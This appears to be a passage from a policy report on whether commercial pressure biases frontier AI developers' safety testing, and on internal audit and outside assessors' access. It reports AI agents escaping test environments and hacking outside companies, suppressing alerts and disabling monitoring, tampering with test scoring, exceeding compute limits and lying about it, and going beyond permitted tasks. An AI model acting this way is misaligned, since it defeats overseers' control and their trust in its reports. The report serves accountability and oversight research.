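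In simplified form, Anthropic's old rule was to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and its new rule is to pause if safeguards are inadequate *and* the company is well ahead of its rivals. The same test result can now lead to a pause or not, depending on the rivals' progress. This is an established case of a developer making its safety threshold depend on its competitive position.

Anthropic explained at length why it made the main change, which loosened commitments that bound only itself. But Zhu found that the explanation left out some of the smaller changes, such as removing a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

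Anthropic's argument may well be right. If a pause would only hand the market to a less careful company, keeping the old promise could do harm. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. Anthropic also assesses both its own safeguards and its own lead, and it could find a reason to continue in either assessment.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

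In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

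Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that it couldn't reliably contain them, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. The office accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the state's inquiries. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

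Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), this figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

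OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the claims.

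California's suit is mainly about danger that the tests themselves created and about what OpenAI told the public, so proving all its allegations would not by itself show that OpenAI's test results were too favourable. The suit could still produce the best evidence so far about motives, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages in which managers discuss deadlines and risks.

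### A test by a competitor

A competitor has no commercial reason to overstate the safety of a developer's models and is one of the few outsiders with similar expertise. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

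Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. It judged that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which gave fewer false answers to factual questions than o3 and o4-mini but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. The Claude models were also worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards.

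The most credible of these findings are those that went against the tester's interests, such as Anthropic's favorable assessment of o3. Criticism of a rival's product needs more caution. Mutual testing could also make both companies lenient, because each can retaliate against a harsh report with one of its own.

The exercise could not affect any decision to release these models because they were already on sale. It also did not measure how biased either company's earlier assessments had been. To measure that, both companies would have had to run the same tests on the same version of a model and compare the results.

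### Results that cost the developer something

Some of developers' decisions also suggest that business interests do not always prevail. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

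OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jain also said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which press accounts don't name. OpenAI decided to hold back the model a day before its annual developer conference, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

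Earlier that month, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training offline got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

Developers have also published embarrassing findings. OpenAI's o3 system card includes METR's finding that the model successfully tampered with the scoring of one test in 5 of 24 attempts. The card also describes an experiment by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, in which a model exceeded a limit on computing credits and then lied about it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It had adopted a policy that September of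 disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records and announced that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, credit both companies for coming forward. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour because nobody had detected its models' breaches when they happened, whereas Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its systems and could have disclosed it itself.

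All of this is established, at least by the companies' own statements. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that internal tests can stop a launch, but is weaker evidence of how OpenAI handles ordinary launches. An agent that ignores its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so safety and business interests both favored stopping this launch. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and after the summer's incidents it had more to lose than usual from a release that went wrong. Finding a danger that customers would never notice, in a model the company badly needed, would be a harder test of its independence.

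### Telling bias from haste

Weighing the bad cases against the good ones can't settle whether business interests have biased developers' safety assessments, because results that companies never published appear in neither list. If two developers each publish five damaging findings in a year, the public record looks the same even if one found five and the other found 50. The bad cases also aren't a fair sample, since journalists and attorneys general look for them.

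Honest mistakes can also look like bias. Rushed or unskilled testers often miss real dangers but rarely report false ones, so their errors tend to favour the company even if nobody intends it. Brundage and colleagues treat limited ability and misaligned incentives as separate weaknesses of internal evaluations. More time and better methods would help much more with limited ability than with incentives.

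Registering tests in advance would let outsiders detect many of the missing results. A developer would give an outside body a list of its planned tests, the model version, the hours it would spend and the result that would count as a pass. Anyone could compare this list with the final system card to see which results were missing and which thresholds had changed. Outsiders would then repeat a random sample of the tests on the same model version, once with the same number of hours as the developer and once with more. As in Gujarat, the developer would not know in advance which tests outsiders would repeat.

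The next table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like. Each number is the percentage of dangerous tasks that testers got the model to complete.

| Tests | Developer | Outsiders, same hours | Outsiders, three times the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release doesn't depend on the result | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| Release depends on the result | 25% | 45% | 60% |

With extra hours, the outsiders' score rises by 15 points on both kinds of test, which suggests that the original schedule was too short. When the hours are equal and the release doesn't depend on the result, the outsiders still score five points more than the developer, so they are probably more skilled. When the release does depend on the result, they score 20 points more. Business interests might explain the difference between these two gaps, (45 − 25) − (45 − 40) = 15 points, if the two kinds of test are equally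 difficult. The difference could come from deliberate manipulation or from sincere wishful thinking. Another warning sign would be a cluster of results just on the safe side of the threshold, like the dust readings that Gujarat's auditors reported just under the legal limit.

Such a study would have only a few frontier developers to draw on, and the ones that agreed to take part might be the ones with the least to hide. It would also need commitments that OpenAI, for one, has not made. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores OpenAI's framework at 25% on replication by outsiders, because OpenAI promises to work with outside testers only when it decides a release warrants it, and does not promise to have any test repeated.

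In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Transluce, an outside evaluator, look for gaps in its tests of whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce could identify tests that OpenAI should have run, but without a list of planned tests made in advance, it would be much harder to tell whether any unwelcome results were left out.

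## Can a team inside the company be protected from business pressure?

Someone inside the company could look directly for missing test results, as long as the managers who want the launch couldn't stop them. Banks and most listed companies already use internal audit for this kind of checking, and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies adopt it too. When he revised the paper in 2024, he found no public sign that any frontier developer had done so.

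The argument starts with the board of directors, which has legal responsibility for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive. But most directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they oversee, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. Internal auditors give the board another source of information. Schuett gives the cautionary example of OpenAI, whose directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt that he had withheld information from them. Altman returned and some of the directors had to resign. Nobody knows whether internal auditors would have changed the outcome, but the directors could have asked them for information.

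### How internal audit works

Internal audit is part of the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). At an AI company, the first line would be the teams that build and sell models, which are responsible for the risks their products create. The second line would be the safety, security and compliance staff, who help those teams but also monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two work as the company claims, and do not build products or run safeguards themselves.

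Safety staff and auditors have different roles in reporting on risk. A chief risk officer tells the board how dangerous a new model is, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells it how far to trust that assessment.

The auditors get their authority from a charter, in which the board sets out their duties and their right to see records, systems and staff. Under the IIA's standards, the chief audit executive answers to the board for the substance of the work, though often to the chief executive for everyday administration. The board approves the audit plan and the budget, and must authorise any appointment or removal of the chief audit executive. It should also have a say in that person's pay, because someone whose bonus depends on the head of product isn't independent.

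Suppose a developer promises that its filters block at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The auditors consider filter failure one of the company's main risks, and the board agrees to put the filters on the year's audit plan. The auditors read the test procedure, interview the staff who ran it, repeat some of the tests, and discover that the staff tested only in English. They send this finding to the managers responsible, who must either commit to a fix by a certain date or accept the risk in writing. After that date the auditors test again. If nothing has changed, or if managers have accepted a risk that seems too high, the chief audit executive takes the matter to the board.

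The auditors can't stop a launch at any point in this procedure. They can only make sure that the board knows about the problem.

The people who test a model during training are often the ones who built it, so Schuett wants auditors to examine how the company chose its tests and to challenge biased readings of the results. Auditors could also check whether the company keeps its promises to pause when safeguards are inadequate, since a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

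Internal audits can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's risk assessment, but Schuett thinks auditors would probably still have found flaws in it, and that fixing them could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such delays can benefit the company too, but managers trying to meet a launch date may well disagree.

### Designing one for an AI company

Schuett left open how a developer should set up such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares options for what to audit, who should do it, how often, and with what access. The table summarises its comparison of what to audit.

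| Auditors examine | Example question | Findings go out of date | Cost | What this misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the danger tests reflect what it can really do? | Quickly | High | Theft of the model |
| The systems around it | Would monitoring detect misuse, and would staff stop it? | More slowly | Medium | How often misuse gets past the model's own safeguards |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Low | Controls that exist only on paper |

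A company that wants to look responsible with little effort will be tempted to audit only its governance. Gomez and colleagues warn against this, citing Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident-response policies but had not fixed a weakness it knew about.

A developer can employ its own auditors, outsource the whole job to a firm, or keep a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the company and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own employer impartially. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share its secrets more widely, and the firm may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement, which they rate as highly as full outsourcing for independence.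 That rating is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the specialists would still depend on the company for their next contract. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Internal audits are usually too slow for AI. Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit could easily describe a model that the company has already replaced. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or about 40% to 50% of the time between releases. More frequent audits also take safety staff away from their work to answer auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly audits of governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest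 areas, and automatic checks of things like access logs, although these checks also need to be audited.

The IIA expects auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI company, this could include a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would be disastrous in the wrong hands. Gomez and colleagues suggest granting such access in tiers, for limited periods and with monitoring. Auditors who see only policies and procedures can confirm that a control exists, but they need interviews and incident records to tell whether staff follow it. If the company won't grant enough access, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

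### What AI companies have instead

Microsoft set up a central AI red team in 2018. It tests products from across the company and answers to management. Under Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, executives review the test results and a recommendation before deciding whether to deploy a powerful model. The red team's findings can give them a reason to delay.

Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to show how the company's methods for making models behave as intended could fail. The team's approach is unusually close to an auditor's, but its members are company researchers. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, gave them no veto. The chief executive and a designated officer decided whether to release a model and then informed the board.

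OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and announced in September that the committee would become an independent committee of the board, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. Below it, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.

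| Body | Reports to | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI red team | Company management | No, executives decide |
| Anthropic's stress-testing team | Company management | No, the chief executive and a designated officer decided under version 2 |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | No, it makes recommendations |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The full board | Yes |
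| Internal audit, as Schuett proposes it | The board | No, but it can warn the board |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal position. But its members are part-time directors, and unless they have auditors of their own, they depend on managers to tell them what is wrong. The committee would be a natural recipient for internal audit reports, but it could not replace the audits.

The people who run safety work below board level also have little security in their roles. OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. His successor left the role within a year, and OpenAI spread the work across several teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The Safety Advisory Group's leadership rotates every year. None of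 this shows that OpenAI was punishing anyone, and it said Madry would still work on safety. But managers could not reassign a chief audit executive without the board's agreement.

### Two reviews of one risk report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The report considered whether the model might use its access to a company's systems to secretly undermine them, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. No single test can rule this out, so the report combined evidence about the model's behaviour, its abilities and the safeguards around it. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own stress-testing team and one by METR, the evaluation nonprofit.

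The stress-testing team had the advantages of employees, who know the systems and can talk to the people who run them. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked from written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist of assumptions. It could judge where the evidence was strong and where it was limited, but mostly relied on Anthropic's answers instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence behind them.

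Both reviewers accepted the conclusion about the level of risk, but each had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. Anthropic kept its conclusion and said it would take the criticisms into account in future reports.

METR's agreement therefore depends on whether Anthropic's answers were right. Suppose the conclusion relies on ten answers, each with an independent 97% chance of being correct. The chance that all ten are correct is 0.97^10, or about 74%. If the reviewer could verify five of them beyond doubt, that chance would rise to 0.97^5, or about 86%. An outside reviewer can add a good deal of confidence by checking even a few facts directly.

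The two reviews also count for less than two independent confirmations, because a mistake in Anthropic's records could mislead both and employees may share their colleagues' assumptions. Using both still makes sense because the reviewers have different weaknesses. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for a salary, and the stress-testers could notice if an answer given to METR didn't match what they saw at work.

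Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 five months earlier, so neither review could delay the launch. Both reviewers agreed with the main conclusion, so the exercise also does not show what Anthropic would have done if either had rejected it.

### How managers influence internal auditors

Older industries offer better evidence about what happens when internal auditors and managers disagree. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America. Of these, 55% said they had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. The survey doesn't show how many complied, and it doesn't distinguish one such instruction in a long career from many. Still, over half had come under this kind of pressure in a profession whose standards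 already provide for access to the board.

Reporting to the board can even make auditors less candid. In experiments by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), experienced internal auditors rated the risk of fraud lower when they reported to the board's audit committee than when they reported to management. They thought taking bad news to the committee was riskier for them personally, presumably because they would have to keep working with the managers they had exposed. A board that wants honest reports therefore has to protect its auditors.

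Many companies also use internal audit to train future managers, and an auditor who hopes to join a department has a reason not to embarrass the people who run it. Messier and colleagues (2011) found that outside auditors charged higher fees to companies that did this. In an experiment from the same study, outside auditors considered internal auditors in this position less objective, though no less competent. Christ and colleagues (2015) linked the practice to poorer financial reporting, although good oversight seemed to offset some of the harm. Both studies compare companies that chose different systems, so other differences between the companies may partly explain the results.

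AI companies would be especially prone to this problem. Schuett notes that few people know both AI and internal audit, so a developer would probably recruit auditors from its own safety teams, and they might expect to return to those teams. The IIA's standards bar auditors from assessing work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, but this rule doesn't address the influence of an auditor's next job, which may matter just as much.

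Boeing's experience shows the risks of a regulator relying on a company's employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers certify parts of a design on its behalf. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose these employees, and they reported to its managers. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes found several cases in which such employees knew of a safety problem but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. Congress changed the law in 2020 to give the FAA a say in who does this work and to forbid managers from interfering.

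These employees made decisions for a regulator, whereas internal auditors inform a board. But they faced the same managers, and the title of FAA representative did not protect them.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The dismissals are established, but the reasons for them are disputed.

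The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article that appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the METR investigation, staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak warned that METR would get too little access. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking.

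OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at the nonprofit Redwood Research who had helped METR analyse the attack. The investigators asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

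Two of the three fired researchers say OpenAI linked their dismissal to their contact with outside assessors. Korbak wrote that managers told him, only verbally, that he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, and Balesni says he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

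OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach also went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

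OpenAI's explanation could be true. Its model designs are valuable, and Anthropic also withholds model architectures from METR's staff, even while giving them wide access. A company may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but OpenAI has not described the violations, so outsiders can't tell a serious leak from a pretext. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the three have asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request is modest, and employees need an answer whoever is right about the firings.

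The dismissals may also affect what assessors learn from other staff. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, but at least some people at OpenAI have probably become more careful. Outside access did not end, since OpenAI made an agreement with Transluce a month after the dismissals. But assessors with a formal right to interview staff can still learn little if those staff fear for their jobs.

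On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier episode mentioned in their letter, which cites The New York Times. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives are said to have answered that slower testing would put the release dates at risk. If this is accurate, it is the kind of warning that internal auditors should take to the board.

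Going to the board without such a channel may be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sharing a memo about security with directors, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. The company later fired him, in April 2024, over an alleged leak.

### Which protections would apply

Whistleblower law protects only some kinds of reports. The most relevant statute for OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously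 injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The Act protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list private assessors like METR. Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring might therefore be protected if he could show that the danger was specific and substantial enough, but his conversations with METR probably would not be. This makes the reason he says OpenAI gave him harder to challenge under this law than the reason he suspects.

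If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI would then have to produce the details it has so far kept private.

Other laws leave similar gaps. An older section of California's Labor Code protects people who report suspected lawbreaking, but building a model whose reasoning is harder to read may not break any law. The main federal protections for corporate whistleblowers concern securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect people who tell federal officials, members of Congress or managers about AI dangers.

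Schuett suggests that internal auditors could serve as a contact for whistleblowers. They don't answer to the managers whom a report might embarrass, and sensitive information would stay inside the company. Since they have authority to investigate, a report to them would probably count as protected under the California Act. This would help an employee with a concern about the company, but not one whose job includes talking to outside assessors. A board could protect those employees by requiring managers to get its consent before dismissing them.

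### Independent enough for whom?

Even with all these protections, critics can say that the public has no reason to trust internal audit. The company pays the auditors, the findings normally stay private, and Schuett concedes that managers often find informal ways to influence the work. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that special corporate structures could not change this.

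Defenders reply that internal auditors serve the board rather than the public, and that they see things outside auditors would miss because they are there all year. They remember what managers promised last time and can check whether a fix worked. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though companies with good internal auditors may also be better run in other ways, which could explain the link.

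The defenders are right that an internal team can help the board, which would often have to rely on executives alone without one. Even auditors who soften some of their findings would tell the board things it wouldn't otherwise hear. But the critics are right that the public may still be unable to judge the company. In the invented example from earlier, an insider discovers 80% of faults and reports half of them. If those reports go only to the board, and the board acts on three quarters of them, the company fixes 30% of its faults. The public learns of none of these faults and can't tell this company from one that fixes nothing.

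Reporting to the board protects auditors from managers, but directors also want the company to raise money and beat its rivals, so they may receive an accurate warning and approve the launch anyway. Better rules for internal auditors can't remove that conflict, but they can reduce the auditors' own stake in the outcome. A developer could pay auditors in cash instead of shares, and make them wait a year or two before taking a job in a team they had audited. It could also announce publicly whenever a chief audit executive leaves, and let that person speak privately with outside assessors beforehand.

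Private meetings of this kind would be useful at other times too. An outside assessor could ask which findings managers had disputed, which fixes were overdue and which areas the auditors had been unable to examine. The assessor could not learn any of this by testing the model.

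## What may outside assessors see, and who controls what they publish?

A developer's terms limit what an outside assessor can discover and how much of it the public learns. The terms for access and publication both changed quickly in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of outsiders work on their premises. The terms differ considerably between the two companies, and OpenAI's also differ from one assessor to another.

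### What each kind of access can test

An assessor's access can range from a free chatbot account to a desk near the people who train the model. Using the example of a model helping someone make a weapon, the table shows which claims about that danger an assessor could test with each kind of access.

| Access | A claim it can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The chatbot refuses an obvious request for help | How often less obvious requests succeed |
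| Programming interface | It refuses at least 99% of such requests | What the model could do for someone who got past the filters |
| Model without safeguards | Even without filters, it couldn't help a novice much | Whether the filters work, and whether the model is holding back |
| Weights and internals | The model isn't hiding what it knows | Whether the developer handles the model as it claims to |
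| Documents and records | The developer ran the tests it described, on the right version | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
| Staff | Staff follow the procedures, and managers heard their objections | Whatever staff forget, don't know or are afraid to mention |

People who test the public product by hand may manage a few hundred requests. A programming interface lets testers send thousands using software, which helps them find rare failures. If a model fails on 1% of requests, a tester who tries 300 has about a 5% chance of seeing no failure, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. So 300 good answers with no failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. With 300,000 good answers, that limit falls to about 0.001%. The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble those of real attackers, and sending more requests doesn't make that assumption more likely to be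 true.

Filters can hide what the model itself can do, so testers often ask the developer to switch them off. OpenAI and Anthropic partly switched theirs off when they tested each other's models for *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Outsiders can also test a model before release. OpenAI has arranged this since GPT-4, and the outside tests of GPT-5 included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

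Assessors also want to read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because it may include remarks that the task could be a test. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read it for their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

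Even full access to a model may not be enough to assess an agent, which combines the model with other software. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An assessor who tests only the model could therefore underestimate the agent. Solaiman also said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

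Other claims concern how the developer made the model, and testing the finished model can't settle them. For example, two models may both let testers shut them down, one because it accepts shutdown in general and the other because its developer trained it to do well on that particular test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies such behaviour, says an assessor needs the training data and logs to tell them apart, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

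Access to a company's documents can show assessors what its public statements left out. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. The public statement was probably true, but it left out most of this uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR could read both versions. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

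Outside assessors need time to read documents properly and someone to answer their questions. When SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, it received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material. Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

### Two short reviews at OpenAI

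The two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt who investigated the Hugging Face attack had much less time. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. That allowed at most 18 person-days of work, and there was far more material than they could read.

They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they acknowledged that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

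This is a bigger problem for what the investigators didn't find than for what they found, because a person can check an alarming message that an agent flags but won't know about one it overlooks. With more days on site, the researchers could have read a random sample of the records themselves and estimated how much the agents had missed.

METR and Redwood also tried a longer arrangement at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and kept the devices it issued them on the premises, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The researchers found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

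OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose independently whether it had. I think the second condition was worse for the public. Readers can be cautious about a report if they know parts are missing, but here they couldn't tell a complete summary from a heavily redacted one. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

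### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and pledged to let outside assessors work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

Neither pledge settled who would control publication. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

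Anthropic announced its terms the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

Anthropic sorts outside assessors into three tiers. Assessors in the first tier, which includes SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations using information Anthropic chooses, and they need its approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to redact certain categories of information, but they may criticise those redactions in public. Assessors in the third tier, which includes METR, have similar publication rights but much wider access.

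Even METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it excludes architecture because METR also works with other developers, so a leak could do a lot of harm, and because the information is rarely relevant to risk. It may share such details when it considers them relevant. But architecture can matter a great deal for safety. An assessor judging how well anyone could monitor OpenAI's Astra, for example, would need to know about the technique that reportedly makes less of its thinking visible.

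Anthropic also decides whether information falls into a category it can redact. METR can object publicly without revealing the information, so readers would know about the dispute but couldn't judge who was right.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR publicly criticised Anthropic well before it got this access. In its May 2026 review of one part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

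Another critical review came out on 20 October, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

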